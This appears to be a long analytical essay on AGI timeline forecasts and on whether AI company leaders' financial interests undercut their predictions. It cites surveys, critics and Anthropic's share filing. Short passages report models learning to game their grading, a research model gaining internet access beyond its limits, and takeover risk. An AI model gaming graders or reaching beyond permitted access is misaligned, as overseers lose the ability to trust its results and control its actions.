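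Experts in an earlier survey, in late 2025, also underestimated AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert expected the best score on a very hard programming benchmark to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 matched the 2030 forecast within weeks of the survey closing. A reader pointed out that a score of 33% meant solving five of 15 problems, so one or two lucky solutions could have made a large difference.

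The panel has come to expect somewhat more of AI. Between mid-2025 and spring 2026, superforecasters raised their estimate of AI's impact by 2040 more than the experts did. In 2025 they most often compared that impact to that of credit cards, but by 2026 they, like the experts, most often compared it to that of electricity. The next two surveys covered AI's risks and benefits, and the institute's summaries give no new dates for AGI.

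Other forecasters have moved their predicted dates for AGI both earlier and later. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) tracks individual forecasts and finds that during 2025 only Benjamin Todd moved his date earlier. From January to April 2026, everyone who changed their date moved it earlier. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reviews five groups of forecasters and concludes that none seems especially reliable.

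### What named sceptics predicted

Sceptics' predictions should be tested in the same way as the leaders', but few sceptics give dates. Marcus is the main exception. He was right to bet that AI would not match people in every kind of intellectual work by the end of 2025. In *25 AI Predictions for 2025*, he also predicted that agents would remain unreliable that year outside narrow uses. This was largely true, although one of those uses, programming, turned out to be very valuable. His bet with Brundage and his five tests for 2029 are still open. AI is probably closest to passing the test of turning ordinary proofs into symbolic form, because Alpöge and Claude wrote their proof in Lean.

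The economist Bryan Caplan made a more specific prediction and did badly. In January 2023, just after ChatGPT earned a D on one of his exams, he bet that no AI would earn A grades on five out of six of them before 2029. GPT-4 earned an A on a new exam that spring.

LeCun's best-known mistake about common sense was to say, in a 2022 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, that a model trained only on text would never learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. Language models were answering such questions correctly within about a year. In 2024, LeCun gave a rough estimate that human-level AI would take "several years if not a decade", and noted on X that this was much the same as Altman's "few thousand days". They disagreed far more about how to build human-level AI than about when it would arrive.

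In June 2025 the president of the Clay Mathematics Institute said people were "very far away from AI being able to say anything serious" about the institute's prize problems. He did not predict when that would change, but AI solved one of the problems 15 months later.

| Sceptic and date | Prediction | Deadline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeCun, 2022 | Text alone never teaches a model that objects move with a table | None | False |
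| Marcus, 2022 | AI fails most of five tests | 2029 | Open |
| Caplan, January 2023 | No AI earns A grades on five of six exams | January 2029 | Almost certainly false |
| Marcus, April 2024 | AI can't match people at all intellectual work | End of 2025 | True |
| Marcus, January 2025 | Agents stay unreliable outside narrow uses | End of 2025 | Largely true |
| Clay's president, June 2025 | AI is very far from contributing to the prize problems | None | False |

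The most cited evidence of scepticism among researchers is a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society. Its *AAAI 2025 Presidential Panel on the Future of AI Research*, published in March 2025, reports that 76% of 475 respondents thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI. The question was about a method and had no deadline, so the answers are weak evidence about the leaders' dates, though people often cite them to argue that AGI is far away. A respondent could expect a new method to produce AGI in 2028 and still answer "very unlikely". It is also unclear whether the reinforcement learning behind the results of 2026 counts as scaling up the approaches of March 2025. No system yet meets the usual definitions of AGI, so the respondents have not been proved wrong.

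### Christiano's warning

Some researchers who don't lead AI companies now warn that dangerous AI could arrive very soon. Paul Christiano helped develop the method of training AI from human feedback at OpenAI. In November 2026 he told an audience in Toronto that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", according to Forbes Australia's *'Sock puppets'* (2026). He worries that training rewards models for high scores instead of for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun and Bengio, said at the same event that superintelligence was closer than expected.

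Christiano hasn't always expected AI to advance so fast. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022), he gave AI an 8% chance of Olympiad gold by 2025, about the same as the AI experts in the tournament, while Yudkowsky gave at least 16%. This makes his warning harder to dismiss as a habit of predicting rapid progress. But he warned of "high risk" without giving a probability, and if no takeover happens by late 2029, that won't prove the risk was low.

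The panel is much less alarmed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that the median expert gave a 1% chance of an AI-related catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2030, even assuming rapid progress. A takeover might kill far fewer people than that, so both forecasts could be reasonable.

### Who was wrong about what

Experts and superforecasters have mostly underestimated how well AI would do on tasks with a definite score or a checkable answer. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters predicted AI test results less accurately than experts did, perhaps because they rely heavily on how often similar things have happened before. That habit works well for wars and elections, which change slowly on average, but badly for a technology whose abilities multiply every year. But by spring 2026, superforecasters expected AI to reach eight-hour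 tasks two years earlier than the experts did.

Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) reports that the median superforecaster also expected AI to pass superforecasters' score on a forecasting benchmark by 2028, compared with 2030 for experts. Many superforecasters thought this would mean little, because the benchmark has many questions about weather, sport and finance, where AI has better access to data. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a reason to emphasise these doubts. In a separate Metaculus contest in summer 2026, the ten best AI systems statistically tied with ten professional forecasters, according to Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*.

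Company leaders have usually erred the other way, most of all when they predicted that AI would surpass humans in general or rapidly change ordinary work. Sceptics did best on those questions. Musk's forecast for 2025 required AI to be good at everything, whereas a benchmark forecast concerns only one kind of task, which companies can train their models specifically to do.

The panel's median date for AGI is 2050. Its mistakes on benchmarks are therefore a reason to expect AGI somewhat earlier, but they don't show how much earlier. AI could keep beating forecasts in mathematics while remaining poor at some part of every desk job. Forecasters' accuracy so far isn't enough reason to trust their long-term forecasts either, because in the 2022 tournament, accuracy on short-term questions was unrelated to views on the long-term risks.

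The tournament's next large group of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have said by then that AGI exists. In 2022 superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the AI experts gave it 9%.

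## Whether the speakers' interests discredit the claim

Unlike most independent forecasters, company leaders can gain a great deal by predicting that AI will soon surpass people, and some critics think this is why they keep predicting it. These critics say the prediction attracts investors and staff, gives the companies a say in how governments regulate them, and shifts attention from the harm AI does now to a distant future.

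### How the prediction pays

The sums involved are large. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) describes OpenAI's funding round of April 2025, which raised up to $40 billion, as the largest ever for a private technology start-up. Anthropic first sold shares to the public in November 2026. It raised more than $81 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, which *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) calls a record. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the company's cash flow for the first half of that year at $3.9 billion. At that rate, buyers paid about 190 times a year's cash flow, so they were paying mainly for the company's prospects.

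A leader can raise a company's value without improving any product by persuading investors that the company is more likely to build superintelligence. Suppose investors think a company will be worth $20 trillion if it builds superintelligence and $1 trillion if it doesn't. If they put the chance of success at 5%, the company's expected value is $1.95 trillion. At 10%, it is $2.9 trillion, almost a trillion dollars more.

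Influence over regulation is harder to measure. Belsunces Gonçalves points to a US Senate hearing in May 2023, where Altman warned about the dangers of AGI while Marcus told senators AGI wasn't close. Someone who describes a danger convincingly may also get to help write the rules. Another of Altman's ventures, Worldcoin, offers a way to prove identity in a world full of AI, so he has a stake in both the problem and a proposed remedy.

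The charge that concern about the distant future draws attention away from the present has the least support. That could happen, but in 2026 people worried about both. In September, when warnings about losing control of AI were at their height, the Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that electricity bills and jobs had helped make AI a central issue in the midterm elections.

### Promises that nobody can check yet

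Belsunces Gonçalves calls the predictions "deep hype". Ordinary hype usually concerns a product that is about to appear, and it collapses if the product disappoints. Deep hype is a promise to transform civilisation at some indefinite time, so investors can't easily tell when it has failed. The paper describes nine kinds of uncertainty that sustain the promise. Four concern AGI itself: what it is, what it would be for, when it will arrive and how it would make money. The other five concern its effects on government, the economy, international rivalry, human survival and ethics. Because so much is uncertain, the same leader can present AGI as a cure for disease to one audience and as a threat to humanity to another.

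This description fits the remarks about the singularity, for which neither Altman nor Musk gave a test, but it fits predictions with deadlines less well. Musk's forecast for 2025 failed publicly, and Legg's can be checked at the end of 2027.

The evidence in the paper is also thin. Belsunces Gonçalves quotes many statements by AI leaders without explaining how he chose them. He asserts that predicted dates often follow funding cycles, but he doesn't compare the two. At least one case doesn't fit, because in January 2025 Altman told people to cut their expectations "100x", less than three months before OpenAI's record funding round. In its account of how public alarm spread, the paper also puts an open letter of March 2023 after the Senate hearing of May 2023.

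A more basic problem is that Belsunces Gonçalves assumes AGI isn't technically feasible. If that is true, the leaders are selling a fiction, but if it is false, some of the same statements may be early descriptions of something real. The paper's explanation of how people would spread a false promise doesn't show that this promise is false.

### How Altman and Amodei write about the future

Barkett (2026), in *The Compulsory Imaginary*, looks at the leaders' writing more closely. The paper compares Altman's *The Intelligence Age* with Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*, which appeared within weeks of each other in 2024, and finds four habits in both:

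- **Disowning prophecy.** Amodei says he wants to "avoid grandiosity", then predicts that AI could double the human lifespan.
- **Making AI seem inevitable.** Altman sums up decades of competing methods and investment decisions as "deep learning worked", as if nobody had chosen anything.
- **Mentioning risks and moving on.** Altman raises the loss of jobs, then points out that nobody today wishes they were a lamplighter.
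- **Making the companies seem necessary.** Neither man discusses his company's revenue, investors or competitors, but each describes a future that readers can hardly imagine without such companies.

Barkett doesn't take these habits as evidence of bad faith, and acknowledges that a close reading can't show whether readers are persuaded. The paper mainly concludes that two rivals with different personalities write alike partly because they hold similar positions. Two essays are very little evidence for that. Barkett would need to compare them with essays by people who believed the same things but had nothing to sell. In 1965, for example, Good was certain of an intelligence explosion, and he had no AI company.

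The leaders' later essays also don't fit the pattern. Altman and Brockman raised the possibility of never building superintelligence, which they would be unlikely to do if they wanted readers to think it was inevitable.

### Ideology and the choice of AGI as a goal

Timnit Gebru, an AI ethicist, and Émile P. Torres, a philosopher, argue that ideology drives the race to build AGI. For their 2024 paper, *The TESCREAL Bundle*, which Jaiswal (2025) summarises under the same title, they studied the writings of leading figures, investigative reporting on money and connections between organisations, and histories of eugenics and related movements. "TESCREAL" is their acronym for seven overlapping movements: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. They trace these back to twentieth-century eugenics through transhumanism, the belief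 that people should use technology to enhance themselves. On DAIR's page about the paper, also titled *The TESCREAL Bundle*, they say that the movement to build AGI uses the language of safety to "evade accountability".

This theory is in tension with the idea that the leaders are only salesmen. If Gebru and Torres are right, many of the people building AGI sincerely believe in it. Proving that the leaders are sincere would therefore not answer Gebru and Torres's criticism, which would be weaker if the leaders were merely selling.

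Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, accepts that the label can help outsiders notice assumptions that people in Silicon Valley share, but objects that Torres treats people who share some assumptions as if they shared a whole ideology. For example, Yudkowsky wants to pause AI research indefinitely, while the investor Marc Andreessen thinks that delay will lead to deaths. Gebru and Torres acknowledge that not everyone working on AGI holds these views. Even if Gebru and Torres are right about the history of these ideas, that history can't settle whether machines will surpass people.

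Their argument about engineering doesn't depend on the history. Engineers test a product against its intended uses, but nobody can list the intended uses of a system that is supposed to do everything. Companies can test such a system on thousands of tasks and still miss the one that matters to a particular customer.

Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, make a related case without accusing anyone of insincerity. They describe six traps that talk of AGI makes worse. In one, the "goal lottery", researchers adopt a goal because of incentives or luck, without good scientific, engineering or social reasons. Their examples include OpenAI's definition of AGI in terms of economic value and the pursuit of top benchmark scores, which bring money and reputation even when they are poor predictors of how a model will perform in use.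 They recommend many specific goals instead of one general one, and want a wider range of people to help choose them.

They admit they can't rule out that better definitions, such as the levels proposed by Morris and colleagues, could solve these problems. But they think the words "intelligence" and "generality" raise such high expectations that interested parties will use them to demand power and resources, however carefully researchers define them.

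The results of 2026 make these critics' position harder to defend, since companies pursuing general systems produced proofs in many branches of mathematics. A goal that people adopt partly for money can still lead to good science. Some of the critics worked for Google or Hugging Face, which have their own interests in what AI researchers pursue, but that doesn't make the critics' arguments wrong either.

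### How much a motive should count

A motive to say something doesn't make it false. It does make the speaker's word weaker evidence, and a standard rule of probability, Bayes' theorem, shows by how much:

new odds = old odds × P(S | H) / P(S | not H)

- H is the hypothesis, here that AI will surpass people by 2030.
- S is the speaker's statement that it will.
- P(S | H) is the probability that the speaker would say so if H were true.
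- P(S | not H) is the probability that the speaker would say so if H were false.

Suppose a listener thinks the claim has a 20% chance of being true, or odds of 1 to 4. A well-informed expert with nothing to gain might make the claim 90% of the time if it were true and 30% of the time if it were false. Hearing it from the expert would triple the odds and raise the listener's estimate to 43%. A chief executive with shares to sell might make the claim 95% of the time if it were true and 90% of the time if it were false, so hearing it from the executive would raise the estimate only to 21%.

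The chief executive's claim should barely change the listener's estimate, but the listener has no reason to lower it below 20%. A critic who treats the motive as evidence that AI won't surpass people is also mistaken.

Evidence that a leader is sincere makes their claim more credible, though still less credible than an impartial expert's. People who thought AGI was impossible didn't found companies to build it, so it isn't surprising that the founders agree with one another. People may also find it easier to keep a belief that earns them a fortune.

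### Evidence that the leaders mean it

Some leaders held these beliefs before they had much to sell. Legg forecast AGI for around 2028 before he co-founded DeepMind. Altman's 2015 warning also came before OpenAI existed, but he was a prominent technology investor by then, so his case is less clear.

Altman's emphasis has also changed over time. In November 2023 he said he didn't think people were going to go extinct, and the only specific harm he discussed in *The Intelligence Age* was disruption to jobs. By late 2026 he was again warning that people might lose control. He may have changed his mind as the evidence changed, but his statements would look similar if he had been adapting them to his audience.

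Warnings about one's own product are more surprising than promises about it. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published its *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*. Future of Life Institute (2025) lists four of Anthropic's leaders among its signatories: Dario and Daniela Amodei, Jared Kaplan and Chris Olah.

If such warnings were simply good advertising, other technology companies should have copied them, but most of their leaders played down the danger. In 2016 Zuckerberg called fear of an AI takeover "more hysterical" than valid, and in 2018 Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, called the idea of an AI overlord "overhyped". However, Meta and Amazon already had very profitable businesses and didn't need claims about superintelligence to raise money.

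Employees' behaviour is useful evidence because speaking to investors isn't most employees' job. By late July 2026, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies had signed a public statement on pacing the development of the most advanced AI. 267 of them signed anonymously, so they can't have been seeking personal publicity. In September, according to Fortune (2026), the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, saying that it and OpenAI cared more about beating competitors than about safety. His resignation suggests that people inside the companies really fear the technology, but it also supports the critics' view of how the companies behave.

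### OpenAI's pauses and the release of internal data

Actions are better evidence of a company's sincerity than words if an insincere company would lose more than it gained by acting the same way. A company that fears its models gains both safety and good publicity from a pause, but one that doesn't fear them gains only the publicity, so it should pause only if the publicity is worth more than the lost time.

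OpenAI announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning on 18 August 2026. From 20 September to 1 October it also stopped training and testing its most capable models, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. Altman and Brockman later said this had put OpenAI at a real competitive disadvantage, but they didn't quantify it. The second pause lasted about 3% of the year, and OpenAI released its 706 mathematical results later in October, so it can't have set the company back very far.

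OpenAI also had ordinary reasons to stop, such as the risk of lawsuits. The pauses are good evidence that OpenAI thought its models could cause serious harm if they escaped. They are weak evidence that it expected the models to surpass human intelligence overall, because software can be dangerous without being intelligent, as computer viruses are.

Anthropic's delay in pretraining its next model may be stronger evidence. Mowshowitz interprets the company's October share filing to mean that, apart from admitting outside evaluators, Anthropic would slow down only if the whole industry did. Anthropic announced the delay eleven days after its shares went on sale, when the news could no longer help sell those shares and might have lowered their price. Nobody will know until January whether Anthropic has kept to the delay.

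Pachocki and Kaplan also gave competitors useful information when they published their companies' loss figures. The figures let outsiders check some of the leaders' claims about the speed of progress, which is more useful than proof of good intentions. But a steeply improving curve also advertises the company, and each man used his company's figures to argue about what kind of limit governments or companies should adopt.

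### Warning about the race while running in it

Critics reply that a warning can also be a boast, because saying that a product might take over the world implies that it is extremely powerful and makes the speaker look responsible. They also point out that the leaders keep building what they warn about.

*The MisAnthropic Statement* accuses Anthropic of using "safety branding to court investors, employees, and the public" while racing to build self-improving AI first, and concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". The Center for AI Safety organised the statement and published it on 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. More than 1,000 people had endorsed it by 24 November. The Center had also organised the 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI, which Amodei signed.

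Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, reports the Center's three charges:

- Anthropic warns about recursive self-improvement but presents it to investors as a central advantage.
- In February 2026 it dropped its commitments to pause regardless of what other companies did.
- It lobbied to weaken AI safety bills.

The signatories include people who rarely agree, such as Marcus, Torres, the Nobel-winning economist Oliver Hart, and Guillaume Verdon, who wants AI to advance as fast as possible, so it is hard to dismiss the statement as the work of one faction. But some have competing interests. Igor Babuschkin, for example, co-founded Musk's xAI and now runs another AI company.

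*Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (Center for AI Safety, 2026) gives little support to the theory that superintelligence is only hype. The Center calls Anthropic's race towards self-improving AI reckless, which it can be only if Anthropic has some chance of building such AI. The Center also complains that Anthropic's actions don't match its warnings, but the warnings could still be correct.

Racing to build AI doesn't prove that company leaders' warnings about it are insincere. Suppose a company's leaders think the chance of catastrophe is 20% if they leave the race to less careful rivals and 15% if they stay in it. They can then believe their warnings and still decide to build. But self-interest gives them a strong reason to overestimate that five-point difference. Their rivals can reason the same way, and if every company stays in because it thinks it is the careful one, they may all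 go faster and make the danger greater for everyone.

A better test is whether a company supports rules that would bind both it and its rivals, since such rules remove the excuse that someone else will race ahead. The record is mixed. In 2024 OpenAI opposed California's Senate Bill 1047, an early attempt at binding safety rules, but two years later Altman was asking for limits that apply to every company. Amodei has called for mandatory government vetting of new systems before release, but the Center for AI Safety accuses his company of weakening bills in private.

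Voluntary promises are weaker evidence because companies can drop them. In Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), the physicist Max Tegmark notes that companies that once broadly prohibited military work now seek it. Anthropic's decision in February fits its argument that limits should apply to everyone, but it also shows how little anyone could rely on its earlier promise to pause alone.

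### What Anthropic tells investors under legal liability

A leader who exaggerates on a podcast risks little more than embarrassment. But a company must file a registration statement, called an S-1, before it sells shares to the American public. If the S-1 contains a materially false statement, investors can sue the company without proving that it meant to deceive them. Anthropic's filing of October 2026 is therefore a useful check on what its leaders say elsewhere.

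Anthropic repeated its warnings in the filing. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes its reference to "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) ranks the listed risks among the most extreme in the history of such filings. The risks fill 93 of 335 pages, or 28%, according to *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026). SpaceX, which owns xAI, used 38 of more than 250 pages to list its risks, or about 15%.

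However, companies have a legal reason to list every danger they can think of, because investors will then find it harder to argue that the company hid the risk if something goes wrong. Readers expect warnings in such a document, so a warning about extinction does Anthropic little harm and is weaker evidence of belief than it seems.

Promises about success expose a company to more legal risk. Mowshowitz finds that recursive self-improvement is Anthropic's central business plan in the filing, and that the company says it will lose to its rivals without recursive self-improvement. Anthropic would be unwise to tell investors this if it privately thought the plan was fantasy. But the wording of such forecasts allows for failure. For example, Anthropic's later statement about its acceleration threshold rested partly on expectations, which are hard to prove false.

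Mowshowitz also thinks Anthropic plays down the danger in the filing and tries to sound like a normal company. This counts against the theory that warnings of catastrophe are mainly a way to attract investors. If they were, we would expect Anthropic to emphasise them in the document it wrote to sell shares. The warnings might still help the company recruit researchers or influence politicians.

Spending is another sign of what a company's leaders expect. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, more than 100 times its annual cash flow at the early 2026 rate. Its leaders must expect demand for AI to grow enormously, but that could happen without AI surpassing people at everything. The commitments are therefore better evidence that they believe in rapid growth than that they believe in superintelligence.

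Private evidence would show more clearly whether leaders believe their claims or are just promoting their companies. Internal messages that emerge in a lawsuit could show whether leaders give colleagues the same dates they give the public. Share sales may help too, because senior executives of listed American companies must report their trades within two business days. A founder who sells a few shares may just want to spread the risk, but one who sold most of them while predicting superintelligence within two years would raise doubts about whether he or she believed the prediction.
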